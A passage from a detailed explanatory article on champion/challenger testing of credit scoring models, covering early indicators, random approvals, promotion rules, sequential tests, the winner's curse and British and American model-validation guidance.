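More applicants can fill the groups faster, but a 12-month outcome still takes 12 months to observe. The OCC says scoring models usually predict behaviour over six months to two years. Burning Cost describes a similar problem for an insurer that sells 3,000 policies a month and gives the challenger 10 percent. After about five months, the insurer could detect a change of two percentage points in the share of quotes that become sales. Detecting a change of three points in the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, would take about 29 months: 17 to sell enough policies and 12 for the claims to develop.

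Lenders therefore look for earlier signs. One is first payment default, when a new customer misses the first payment. FICO's *Conducting Experiments in Credit Management* also recommends watching where applicants abandon the form and how quickly new customers start using their credit. These measures can reveal a broken application page or a wave of fraud within weeks.

Early missed payments are less reliable for choosing the better model. A missed first payment can result from fraud or from the customer never setting up the payment, whereas many later defaults follow a lost job or growing debts. A challenger that is good at catching fraud but bad at spotting people who have borrowed too much could look excellent after two months and poor after eighteen. Interest-free introductory periods can also delay defaults.

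Early results from higher credit limits can be especially misleading. Customers may borrow more immediately and interest income may rise within weeks, but those who can't repay take months to default. Burning Cost warns of the same pattern in insurance, where a model that sets prices too low attracts customers before their claims arrive.

A bank can check an early indicator against older loans. If ranking past strategies by missed payments at three months gives the same order as ranking them by losses at 18 months, the bank can put some trust in the indicator. But the relationship may not hold if the challenger approves a new kind of borrower. A surge in missed first payments is a good reason to stop a test, but a low number is less informative because most of the risk is still to come.

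### Challengers designed to gather information

Jennings recommends using some challengers to gather data rather than to win, a method he calls "controlled variation". Suppose a bank has always given its safest customers the highest credit limits. Its records will show few defaults among people with high limits, but not what would happen if it raised a riskier customer's limit. The bank can find out by randomly giving similar customers limits of $1,000, $2,000 or $4,000, then comparing their borrowing and defaults.

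FICO's *Push boundaries to accelerate analytic learning* recommends designed experiments, which measure how customers respond to particular actions by the bank. They can test two changes at once without confusing their effects. For example, a bank could try two credit limits and two interest rates in all four combinations. Every account helps measure both effects, and the bank can also see whether a high limit does more harm at the higher rate. FICO gives no figures for how much lenders gain this way.

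### Approving some applicants below the cutoff

A bank can also approve a random sample of the people it would normally decline. This gives it real outcomes to use instead of the assumptions of reject inference. The cost depends on how far below the cutoff the bank lends. With the same profit and loss per account as before, a thousand loans with an 8 percent default rate would lose $60,000, and a thousand with a 20 percent default rate would lose $300,000.

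The cost can be high. Monedo's random sample in Spain contained about 530 more bad loans than the lender would have expected from the same number of normal approvals. Such samples are rare, and Kozodoi and colleagues knew of only one earlier series of credit scoring papers that had one.

The bank can reduce the cost by approving more people near the cutoff and fewer far below it. If it approves one in ten just below the cutoff and one in a hundred further down, it can estimate how the whole rejected group would have performed by counting each loan in the first group ten times and each loan in the second a hundred times. These weights are exact because the bank chose the probabilities. However, a few defaults among the loans that count a hundred times can change the estimate a lot. Smaller loans would also cost less, but someone who can repay $200 may not be able to repay $2,000.

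A bank can also approve the applicants whose outcomes would improve the model most. *Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) compares several ways of choosing them, weighing the cost of risky loans against the improvement in the scorecard. In its preliminary results, query by committee, which picks the cases where a group of models' predictions differ most, was best for both prediction and profit. Because these borrowers are chosen for being unusual, their default rate can't be used to estimate that of rejected applicants in general. A bank still needs to approve some applicants at random to compare two models fairly.

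### Why bandits work poorly for loans

A fixed split keeps sending customers to the worse model until the test ends. A bandit algorithm is meant to send fewer customers to the worse model, though it still sends a few in case that model improves. Brinkmann argues that bandits suit tests too small to reach a clear result. The models often differ little in such tests, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

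The method depends on quick results. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) points out that when outcomes arrive late, the algorithm learns nothing for a long time, however many choices it makes. At 10,000 loans a month, a bank would make 120,000 loans before the first one had a 12-month record. *Impatient Bandits* deals with recommendations, where the final measure is a user's engagement over 60 days. Its algorithm updates its estimate of that measure using each day's activity, and can remove most of the uncertainty early if daily activity predicts the 60-day result well. For loans, the equivalent of daily activity would be early payments, so a bandit could move customers towards a model whose borrowers default later but no less often.

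Changing the shares can also distort the comparison. Suppose both models' loans default at 4 percent in spring and 6 percent in autumn, because the economy has weakened. The bank makes 10,000 loans in each season, and the challenger's share rises from 10 percent in spring to 60 percent in autumn. Over both seasons, the champion's default rate is 4.6 percent and the challenger's is 5.7 percent, even though the models performed equally well. The challenger's rate is higher only because most of its loans were made in autumn. This can also happen when a bank raises the challenger's share by hand, so analysts should compare loans made in the same month.

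### When the groups affect each other or the economy changes

A live split assumes that one customer's model doesn't affect another customer's results. This assumption can fail if a husband and wife are in different groups and the one with the higher limit borrows for both. It can also fail if a broker learns which applications are approved and changes later applications to match. The groups may also share debt collectors. If many of the challenger's borrowers fall behind, the collectors may have less time for the champion's, and losses will rise in both groups.

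The bank can assign each household or broker entirely to one model. This separates the groups better but leaves fewer independent cases, so the test usually needs more accounts. Separate tests can also interfere with each other. FICO's example avoids this by giving the credit-limit and collections tests different customers. If the bank assigned customers to each test independently, 1 percent would be in both.

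Running both models at the same time protects the comparison from a general rise in defaults, which affects both groups, but the better model may not stay better. A challenger that relies heavily on current income might do well while jobs are secure and badly when layoffs begin. A test that takes two or three years may also finish after the market has changed. The bank can check whether the gap between the models is stable across each month's loans, but it can't test how they would perform in a recession that hasn't happened.

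### Treating similar applicants differently

In a live split, two people with the same records can get different answers on the same day. US law doesn't forbid this in itself. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have exercised their consumer credit rights, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Credit Card Account Management Examination Guide* (2015). Assigning customers to a model by a hash of their customer number uses none of these facts.

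The challenger itself could still put a protected group at a disadvantage. Regulation B, which implements the Act, used to include an "effects test" for neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harmed such groups. The CFPB removed that test effective July 21, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the agency had already shifted its supervision towards direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

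The law is still in dispute. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations, including the National Urban League, sued over the change in October 2026. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's own rule on such effects, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

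Lenders therefore still have reason to compare results by group, including repayment among the challenger's additional borrowers. This is difficult for small groups because they have few defaults. A group that makes up 5 percent of customers would have about 600 of the 11,900 challenger accounts and, at a 4 percent default rate, about 24 defaults.

The Act also entitles declined applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Those reasons have to come from the model that declined them, so the challenger must be able to produce reasons before it declines anyone. Telling an applicant that a test assigned her to a stricter model wouldn't explain which facts about her finances counted against her. Random approvals below the cutoff are easier to defend because they only add approvals, and everyone else gets the same answer as before, for the same reasons.

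A lender can answer the fairness objection by saying that nobody knows in advance which model is better, and that an untested champion may be wrongly declining people who would repay. FICO stresses that a challenger affects few customers and is easy to stop. These arguments work well when the lender expects the challenger to be at least as good as the champion. They are weaker when the lender charges some customers more just to see how they respond, because it knows those customers will be worse off. They are also weaker when it makes random loans to people who will probably default. Those who repay get credit they would otherwise have been refused, but the rest are left with a debt and a damaged credit record.

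British insurers face a similar question under the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty rules when two customers with identical profiles pay different prices. Burning Cost recommends shadow runs by default and legal approval before any live split. It suggests that the legal questions become harder once the challenger's share passes 20 percent.

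## Deciding when to promote the challenger

A bank that waits for the results before deciding what counts as success can usually find something the challenger did well. In *AI-BAAM*, the scoring system for small Malaysian businesses, bank officers review a challenger once it "consistently outperforms" the champion, but there is no figure for how much better it must be or for how long. A manager who likes the challenger could accept three good months, while a sceptic could insist on a year. A bank can avoid that argument by setting a main measure, guardrail metrics, a minimum worthwhile gain and a test length before the test starts.

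### Writing the rule

The bank from the earlier examples opens 10,000 accounts a month, earns $100 on a good account and loses $1,900 on a bad one. If the challenger changes only whom the bank approves, the main measure can be the default rate at 12 months. If it also changes credit limits or prices, profit per applicant is safer. The bank also needs guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set margin, however well the challenger does on the main measure. These might be the share of customers who close their accounts, the number of complaints and the gap in approval rates between groups. The test could last 12 months, plus another 12 to observe the results of the last loans.

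The minimum worthwhile gain depends on what promotion costs. The bank's average profit per account is $100 minus $2,000 times the default rate, or $20 at a default rate of 4 percent. Cutting that rate by 0.25 percentage points adds $5 per account, or $600,000 a year. If new software, checks and staff training cost $600,000, and the bank wants to recover that within a year, the challenger must cut the default rate by at least 0.25 percentage points.

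Spotify, the music streaming company, has published its rule for releasing changes in unusual detail. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sorts measures into four types. Success metrics should improve, and guardrail metrics may worsen only within a margin. Deterioration metrics block a release if they get significantly worse, and quality metrics check the experiment itself. In one example, a change should increase the minutes of music people play without reducing podcast listening by more than the margin. It must not cause significantly more crashes, and the two test groups must be the sizes the company intended. Spotify releases a change if at least one success metric improves and every other check passes. A bank could use the same structure.

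Another option is to add all the measures into one score, as the customer-service system in *CARE* (2026) does, but a gain on one measure can then hide a loss on another.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

A superiority test asks whether the challenger is better than the champion. A non-inferiority test asks whether it is at worst only slightly worse, by less than a margin *m* chosen in advance. Both can use the same 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true difference. Let *d* be the challenger's improvement over the champion, with a negative value if it is worse. The conditions are:

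- Superiority: the lower end of the interval for *d* is above 0.
- Non-inferiority: the lower end of the interval for *d* is above −*m*.

Suppose that after a year of a 90/10 split, 4.0 percent of the champion's 108,000 accounts have defaulted, compared with 3.5 percent of the challenger's 12,000. The improvement is 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.85. The lower end is above zero, so the challenger passes the superiority test. However, the lower end is below the minimum worthwhile gain of 0.25 points, so the bank can be confident that the challenger is better but not that promotion will pay for itself.

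The bank should decide beforehand how to treat such a result. A lenient rule requires the estimate to exceed 0.25 points and the lower end of its interval to exceed zero. A strict rule requires the lower end to exceed 0.25 points. If the true improvement is 0.5 points, a test needs about four times as many accounts to have the same chance of passing the strict rule as the lenient one.

Now suppose account closures are a guardrail metric with a margin of one percentage point. Customers close 10.0 percent of the champion's accounts and 10.4 percent of the challenger's. The interval for *d* runs from −0.97 to 0.17, so the challenger just passes. With half as many accounts and the same rates, the interval would run from −1.21 to 0.41, and the challenger would fail. In an ordinary test, the difference would not be significant in either case. Because that can mean the test was too small to detect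 the harm, a guardrail needs a non-inferiority test.

Non-inferiority on the main measure can also be enough when the challenger has another advantage, such as being cheaper to run or easier to explain to declined applicants. But small losses add up. If five successive champions each raise the default rate by 0.2 points, and each passes the test against the one before, the default rate rises by one point in total. The bank can prevent this by also comparing each challenger with a fixed reference model.

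### Measuring several things at once

If a bank lets a challenger win on any of several measures, each added measure raises the risk that it wins by chance. With eight independent measures and a 5 percent risk of a false result on each, the chance of at least one false result is 34 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of measures. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, applied Spotify's rule to 1,296 of the company's experiments. Under that rule, Spotify would have released the change in 32.3 percent of comparisons without the correction and 23.1 percent with it. The experiments can't show how many of the releases prevented by the correction were real improvements. However, Schultzberg cites an estimate that about 70 percent of the effects companies test on one commercial platform are zero, which suggests that many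 were not.

Guardrails don't need this correction because the challenger has to pass all of them, so adding one can only make promotion harder. However, a good challenger may fail one by chance. If a harmless challenger has an 80 percent chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33 percent chance of passing them all. Raising the chance for each guardrail to 96 percent brings the chance of passing all five back above 80 percent, but requires a larger test. A bank that adds a guardrail for every department's concerns without adding accounts to the test will rarely promote a challenger.

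### Stopping at the first good result

Managers can look at the results each month without harm if the bank waits until the planned end of the test to decide. Promoting the challenger at the first significant result raises the chance of replacing the champion with a model that is no better.

If the models are equally good, a single test has a 5 percent chance of falsely showing a difference. If the bank tests five times, at equal steps through the data, and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14 percent, and with ten tests it is about 19 percent. Half of these false results favour the challenger, so the risk of promoting a model that is no better rises from 2.5 percent to about 7 percent with five tests and nearly 10 percent with ten. The risk rises because the measured gap between the models drifts up and down as results come in. The test continues after a month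 that is unlucky for the challenger, but a lucky month can end it before later results offset the luck.

Sequential tests allow for several looks by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. In a group sequential test, the bank plans the number of looks and divides the 5 percent risk among them. With five looks, it could use a level of about 1.6 percent each time. It could also start with a very strict threshold and relax it later. In one common version, the difference must exceed about 4.6 standard errors at the first look but only 2.04 at the fifth, close to the usual 1.96. This second design suits a lender because only a very large early difference would justify promoting a model based on its first few months of loans.

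Other methods let an analyst check results at any time, but their wider intervals mean that real gains take longer to detect. According to Schultzberg, Spotify uses group sequential tests almost exclusively because they are more likely to detect a real gain when results come in batches. A bank's monthly loan results also come in batches.

Stopping a test because the challenger seems to be doing harm can't cause a false promotion, but it can cause a false rejection. A bank that checks 20 measures every month and stops whenever one looks bad will abandon many good challengers. It therefore needs stricter thresholds for stopping as well, except for faults so serious that it would stop without a statistical test.

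### Why winners disappoint

The challenger with the best test result out of many tends to perform worse after promotion than it did in the test. Suppose a bank tests ten challengers on 12,000 accounts each, and all of them have the same true default rate as the champion, 4.0 percent. By luck alone, the lowest measured rate among the ten will average about 3.7 percent. If the bank promotes that challenger, its default rate will return to about 4.0 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

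This effect, often called the winner's curse, can occur with fewer than ten challengers. A rule that promotes only significant winners favors challengers whose measured gains were inflated by chance, and the exaggeration is worst in small tests. Schultzberg compares two results that both show a gain of 4.5 percent, one with an interval from 4.1 to 4.9 percent and the other with an interval from 0.1 to 9.0 percent. Both are significant, but only the first is a reliable guide to later performance.

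A bank can correct for this using its own history. Suppose the true gains of its past challengers averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The challenger that cut defaults by 0.5 points in the earlier example had a standard error of about 0.18. If both the gains and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best forecast of its true gain is 0.5 × 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.18²), or about 0.28 points, which is only just above the minimum worthwhile gain. Alternatively, the bank can test the winner again on new customers, or keep a small share of customers on the old champion after promotion, to get results unaffected by the luck that helped the challenger win.

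### A challenger that is still learning

A challenger may still be improving while it is being tested. Lenders often build challengers to use a new source of information, such as applicants' bank transactions, which their old loan files don't contain. The champion may have learned from hundreds of thousands of loans, while the challenger starts with a few hundred and improves as more arrive. A lender that judges the challenger too soon may reject a model that would have become the better one, but waiting too long means losing the benefit of using it.

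*The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) treats promotion as an economic decision. At each decision point, the bank can switch to the challenger, discard it for good, or continue collecting data. New data and each retraining cost money, and switching may have a one-off cost. Money the bank has already spent should not affect the choice between switching and discarding, because neither choice recovers it.

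The best time to switch depends on how quickly the challenger learns. Suppose the bank plans over *T* periods and gets *n* new loans in each. After *t* periods, the challenger earns this much more per loan than the champion:

*G*(*t*) = *g* − *b*(*nt*)^(−*α*)

Here *g* is the advantage the challenger would have with unlimited data, *b* is its initial handicap, and *α* is how fast the handicap shrinks. If the bank switches after *t* periods, it earns *n*(*T* − *t*)*G*(*t*) over the rest of the plan, before costs.

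Waiting one more period gives up that period's gain, which is close to *ng* once the challenger has learned most of what it can. In return, the model is slightly better for all the remaining periods, of which there are nearly *T* if the switch comes early in the plan. The total value of that improvement is about *nT* × *αbn*^(−*α*)*t*^(−1−*α*). At first it is larger than the loss from waiting, but it shrinks as learning slows. The bank should switch when the two are equal, which happens at about:

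*t* = (*αbT*/(*gn*^*α*))^(1/(1+*α*))

The best evaluation time is proportional to *T*^(1/(1+*α*)). A bank that expects to use the model for eight times as long should evaluate it for about 2.8 times as long if *α* is 1, and four times as long if *α* is ½. It should switch sooner if the challenger's eventual advantage is larger or loans arrive faster.

In this simple version, the costs of data and switching determine whether the challenger is worth adopting, but they don't change the best date to switch. The bank pays the same for each loan's data before and after the switch, and pays the switching cost once, whenever it switches. Retraining costs can change the date, because every extra round of evaluation adds to them. One way to limit them is to retrain less often, such as each time the data has doubled instead of every month.

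### Deciding without knowing the learning speed

A bank doesn't know *α* in advance, but Digalakis and colleagues show that it can do nearly as well by stopping after a time of order *T*^(2/3). Under standard assumptions about how complex the model can be, the gap between the model's performance and the best it could achieve shrinks roughly as 1/√*t*, where *t* is the waiting time. Over the whole plan, the loss from that gap is about *T*/√*t*, and the loss from waiting is about *t*. The two are equal when *t* is *T*^(2/3).

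The benchmark is an "oracle", an imaginary decision-maker who knows the whole learning curve. A rule that stops on this scale and chooses correctly whenever the stakes are large falls short of the oracle by at most an amount of order *T*^(2/3)√(log *T*). The potential gains grow in proportion to *T*, so the shortfall becomes a small share of them over long plans. But the result shows only how the right stopping time grows with *T*. For a plan of 1,000 weeks, *T*^(2/3) is 100, yet the right time could be 30 weeks or 300, depending on constants the bank doesn't know.

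### The Lending Club test

The researchers tried three kinds of promotion rule on 705,302 loans that Lending Club made between May 2014 and April 2017, about 21 percent of which defaulted. The champion used seven facts about each loan and borrower, such as income and FICO score, and was trained on 189,250 loans from 2014 and 2015. From 2016, the challenger could also use 22 more, including the number of open credit lines and Lending Club's own loan grade. There were eight decision points, the first after 500 loans and the last after 127,500. The researchers repeated the test on 30 samples, keeping the loans in date order.

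They focused on two cases. When the challenger was a logistic regression (a simple, widely used scoring model) and training was expensive, the oracle switched at about the fourth decision point. When the challenger was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and training was cheap, the oracle switched at about the sixth.

The one-shot rule evaluates the challenger once, on a date fixed in advance. Setting that date at the fourth decision point worked well in the first case but was too early in the second. Deciding after the first batch, or buying all the data before deciding, was unprofitable in both cases.

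The greedy rule calculates a cautious and an optimistic estimate of the value of switching. It switches if the cautious estimate is positive, stops if the optimistic one is negative, and otherwise continues testing. Its results varied widely between samples. The first three estimates were noisy and often negative, so it sometimes discarded a challenger that would have become profitable. In theory, the rule can allow for repeated looks by using wider intervals between the two estimates, about 25 percent wider for eight looks than for one. But in the experiment, the researchers tuned the width to improve the results and used intervals less than a third as wide as the theory requires.

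The look-ahead rule also estimates how fast the challenger is improving, projects that improvement forward, and continues the test if waiting looks more valuable than stopping now. The best version uses the two latest results and adds an allowance for error, so that one bad estimate doesn't end the test. It came close to the oracle in both cases and varied least between samples. Another version, which fits a trend through three results, tended to switch too late in the first case, where even a short delay was costly because training was expensive.

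The look-ahead rule still has limits. When the researchers made data ten times as expensive, the oracle could make a very small profit with the logistic regression, but the rule switched slightly later, at decision point 4.9 on average compared with 4.0, and lost money. With LightGBM, the rule correctly chose to discard every time.

The decision was easier in the study than it would be at a bank. The researchers left out three facts, including the interest rate, partly to widen the gap between the models, so the study doesn't show how often new data is worth buying. They set the switching cost to zero in the two main cases. They also let the challenger learn from each batch of loans as soon as it arrived. The loans ran for three or five years, so a real lender would have to wait for the repayment results.

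### Choosing a new champion every month

*PDx*, the updating system for digital lenders, uses a much simpler promotion rule. Each month it trains four kinds of model twice, once with the latest loans added to the old data and once with the oldest loans also dropped to make room. The published algorithm then promotes whichever model, old or new, has the highest AUC on the latest loans with known results. It requires no minimum gain or significance test and ignores the cost of switching, although people also review the models.

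*PDx* reports results for three sets of loans, using quarters for the small-business loans and months for the other two. The table compares the *PDx* champion with the unchanged original model.

| Loans | Original model, first period (AUC) | Original model, twelfth period (AUC) | *PDx* champion, twelfth period (AUC) | Changes of champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 | 6 |
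| US small businesses | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 | 7 |
| Indian two-wheelers | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 | 9 |

Updating clearly helped in all three, though it only slowed the decline for the two-wheeler loans. But the comparison was with never updating, so the results don't show that a bank should choose a new champion every month. The results for the small-business loans suggest that it often doesn't need to. There, one well-timed replacement provided the whole gain for four quarters. The champion chosen for the third quarter stayed in place throughout, and in the last of the four its AUC was 0.950, compared with 0.901 for the original model.

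Some promotions were based on very small differences. For the third month of Lending Club loans, the winning model had a validation AUC of 0.690, and the runner-up had 0.687. With so many models competing each month, some of the winner's lead is likely to be luck. Choosing wrongly between two nearly equal models does little damage to predictions, but the bank still pays to replace the model.

Requiring a minimum gain would avoid many of these changes, but it would also mean missing smaller gains. Suppose a bank promoted a challenger only if it raised the AUC by at least 0.02. On the Lending Club loans, the monthly champions didn't lead the original model by that much until the tenth month. The rule would have kept the original model in place until then, and the bank would have missed an AUC gain of between 0.014 and 0.018 in each of the previous seven months.

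### Switching too often or too late

A falling AUC doesn't prove that a replacement would do better. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on computer networks, treats whether the data has changed and whether a retrained model would be more accurate as separate questions. An alarm only indicates that the data has changed. In the twelfth quarter of the small-business loans, one of the retrained models had an AUC of 0.905, well below the 0.948 of the previous quarter's champion. If the bank had automatically replaced its champion with that model, its predictions would have been worse.

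The best interval between promotions depends on how fast the champion falls behind a newly trained model and how much a promotion costs. Suppose the gap between their default rates grows by 0.1 percentage points a month. At $2,000 per extra default and 10,000 accounts a month, the monthly loss grows by $20,000 each month. If the bank replaces the champion every *k* months and each promotion costs *F*, its average monthly cost is about *F*/*k* + $10,000*k*. This is lowest when *k* is √(*F*/$10,000). If a promotion costs $600,000, the bank should replace the champion about every eight months. If automation cuts the cost to $10,000, it should do so every month. If a promotion costs $600,000 but the gap grows only a fifth as fast, it should do so about every 17 months.

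This calculation assumes that every new model is better, which the bank has to test. The 90/10 test described earlier takes two years, but this bank should replace its champion after eight months. Even a faster design would have to wait a year for each loan's outcome. A lender whose models age this quickly therefore has to promote some of them based on past loans and early missed payments, and keep checking the full results after promotion.

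## Who approves a model change in a bank

The analysts who built a challenger usually want it to win, and the manager whose lending it would increase may want that too. If they also judge the test, they can choose a sample that favors the challenger or explain away a failed guardrail metric. Banks therefore use independent validation, in which qualified people who did not build the model review it and can have it changed or stopped.

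Validators usually recommend whether to approve a model change, and someone else decides. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects each bank to name a committee or person with the authority to approve models and the responsibility for making sure the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. The PRA set out these expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), which took effect in May 2024.

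### Effective challenge

Supervisors call the standard for this review "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a challenger has cut the default rate from 4.0 to 3.5 percent in a live split test. A competent validator would ask whether the bank set its promotion rule before the test, and how the developers treated rejected applicants. A validator whose bonus depends on the volume of lending has a reason not to ask these questions. A junior validator may ask them and be ignored, which is why the PRA wants validators to have access to the board or its committees.

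Validators have three main tasks. They check whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense for its purpose, which is called conceptual soundness. They compare its predictions with what happened, which supervisors call outcomes analysis. After the bank starts using the model, they check that monitoring would reveal a decline in performance. Internal auditors then check that the validators are doing this properly, without repeating the validators' work.

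Independence can conflict with expertise, since the people who know a model best are often those who built it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve let developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed that work critically and did further checks. The PRA is stricter with banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Their validators must not share a manager with the developers or with the model's owner, who is accountable for its performance.

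### How much scrutiny a model gets

A large bank may have hundreds of models and too few validators to examine them all closely. The PRA expects the bank to sort its models into tiers by materiality and complexity. Materiality covers how much money or how many customers a model affects, and how much the bank relies on it for important decisions. A scorecard that decides every credit card application would rank far above a model that forecasts calls to a branch.

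The review also depends on the size of the change. A bank might approve a small adjustment to a scorecard's points after a short review, but examine a challenger that uses applicants' bank transactions almost as if it were a new model. The PRA expects banks to write down in advance what makes a change material and who must approve it. Otherwise, a team in a hurry could describe a new model as a minor update.

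A challenger that decides 5 percent of applications in a live split affects few customers, so a bank could justify a lighter review before the split and a full one before promotion. The lighter review still has to cover faults that could do serious harm at 5 percent, such as unlawful discrimination or very high credit limits.

### What British supervisors expect

The PRA expects developers to compare a model with available challengers "where practicable". It uses "challenger" more broadly than lenders do. A challenger can be another version of the same theory or a model built on different assumptions, and the bank need not intend to replace the current model with it. For example, a bank that uses a complex model of many decision trees could compare it with a simple logistic regression. If the two disagree sharply about a group of applicants, validators know to examine that group. A bank that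 has made few such comparisons should account for the extra uncertainty when it assigns the model to a tier.

For a material change, the PRA also expects parallel outcomes analysis, which compares the outputs of the old and new versions with real outcomes. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans whose outcomes are known, and 460 of them defaulted. The old version predicted 400 defaults and the new one predicts 470, so the new version is closer overall. But among the 1,000 self-employed borrowers, 58 defaulted, and the old version's prediction of 60 was closer than the new version's 40. The validators might approve the new version for borrowers who are employees and keep the old one for the self-employed.

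Like any replay, that comparison leaves out the people the old version rejected. The PRA deals with this indirectly. If the development data don't represent the customers the model will be used on, the bank should assess the effect and tell the model's users. It should also get independent validation of any adjustment for the missing data, which would include the assumptions behind reject inference.

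Some models retrain automatically, and their small changes can add up. Suppose a bank counts a change as material if it moves the average predicted default rate by more than 0.5 percentage points. A model whose average prediction rises by 0.1 points a month would never trigger a review, yet after a year it would be 1.2 points above the version the validators approved. The PRA therefore expects banks to test for material changes that build up over time. To detect them, a bank has to compare the current version with the last one its validators reviewed, not just with last month's.

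When validators find a serious fault, the bank can bar the model from certain uses or allow it only under strict controls, instead of withdrawing it. The PRA treats the use of an unapproved or unvalidated model as an exception, which should be temporary and have senior management's support. For its most important models, the bank needs written rules for such exceptions before they arise.

In a footnote, the PRA suggests that a bank may use a decommissioned model as a challenger. If the old champion keeps scoring applications in a shadow run, the bank can see whether its replacement still predicts better a year later. The old champion can also serve as the fixed reference model for later challengers. But the bank must keep supplying the old model's inputs, which may be expensive if the model depends on a discontinued data source.

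### What American supervisors changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk management, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

The new version keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation. It still covers models that a bank buys from a supplier, even if the supplier won't reveal the code. The table shows where the agencies loosened their approach.

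| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates using theories and assumptions | Only complex methods of this kind |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the result | People independent enough to be objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
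| How often | A review of every model at least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Minor models | Less complex controls where models matter less | The bank may simply list them and watch for changes in performance or importance |

The narrower definition excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. A new scorecard would normally count as a model, but a rule that declines anyone under a certain income might not. The guidance therefore might not apply to a change in strategy that a bank tests as a challenger, even if the change affects many lending decisions. The PRA expects banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rules that matter to the business, even when those rules aren't models.

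The agencies also state that SR 26-2 doesn't set enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound banking. So a bank that skips validation isn't breaking a rule, but it could still face action if the unvalidated model causes heavy losses.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The agencies accept that an urgent business need may sometimes require a bank to use a model sooner. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, if a sudden recession made the champion unreliable, a bank could use an unvalidated challenger for 5 percent of applications, cap the credit approved and check the results every week. The bank would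 still need to finish validating the challenger.

### Live splits are optional

Neither the American agencies nor the PRA tells banks to run live splits. The PRA asks for comparisons with challengers and with real outcomes, and a bank can make both using stored applications. The American agencies mention comparison with other models as one way to assess a model's design. The OCC has described challenger strategies to its examiners since 1996, but only as a practice they may encounter.

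Supervisors have good reasons not to require banks to split live customers between the champion and the challenger. A model that estimates losses in a severe recession has no stream of customers to divide, and a small lender might wait many years for enough defaults to compare the two models. But a bank can satisfy its supervisor without lending to the people only the challenger would approve, so validators who want evidence of how those people repay have to ask for it themselves.

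### When validation becomes paperwork

Reports and signatures are easier to inspect than good judgement, so a bank can produce a thick validation file without anyone seriously looking for faults in the model. Fixed schedules can make this worse by taking up validators' time with models that haven't changed. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions in a note that the agency told community banks in 2025 that its guidance didn't require annual validation, which some banks had presumably been treating as a requirement.

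In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase changed the model it used to estimate how much one of its investment offices could lose on a bad day. The new version roughly halved the estimate. According to the bank's investigation, published a year later, staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum where its developer had intended an average. The bank's validation group had noticed that the manual process was prone to error but approved the model with a plan to automate it later. The office lost about $6 billion that year, and the bank went back to the old model in May. The faulty estimate made the office's positions look safer while they were growing, though it didn't cause the losses by itself.

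This case shows why finding a problem isn't enough, though a single case can't show how often validation fails. The validators saw the weakness in the spreadsheets, but the bank used the model before fixing it. The PRA later required the approving authority to see that recommendations are carried out, which addresses this failure directly, although a committee can still accept a promise to fix something later.

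The American changes could help or hurt validators. A validator who no longer has to review every minor model each year has more time for an important challenger. But a validator's influence may depend partly on managers' fear of the supervisor, and SR 26-2 reduces that fear. The wider policy is also in dispute. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks.

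A bank can test its validators by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether they catch it. The shadow comparison for the ship-monitoring software used a similar method. The bank can also count how many findings led to a change in a model, and how many were still open after the model went live. A validation group whose findings never delay or change anything probably has too little influence.

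### Generative AI falls outside the American guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The agencies excluded them because both are new and changing quickly. Other AI models remain covered, so the guidance would apply to a machine-learning credit score but not to a chatbot that answers questions about a loan.

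Banks still have to manage the risks of excluded systems under their general controls, as the American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also in American Banker, objects that the agencies have left bankers to work out the details alone. State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite course from the federal agencies, Pape (2026) reported in September in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

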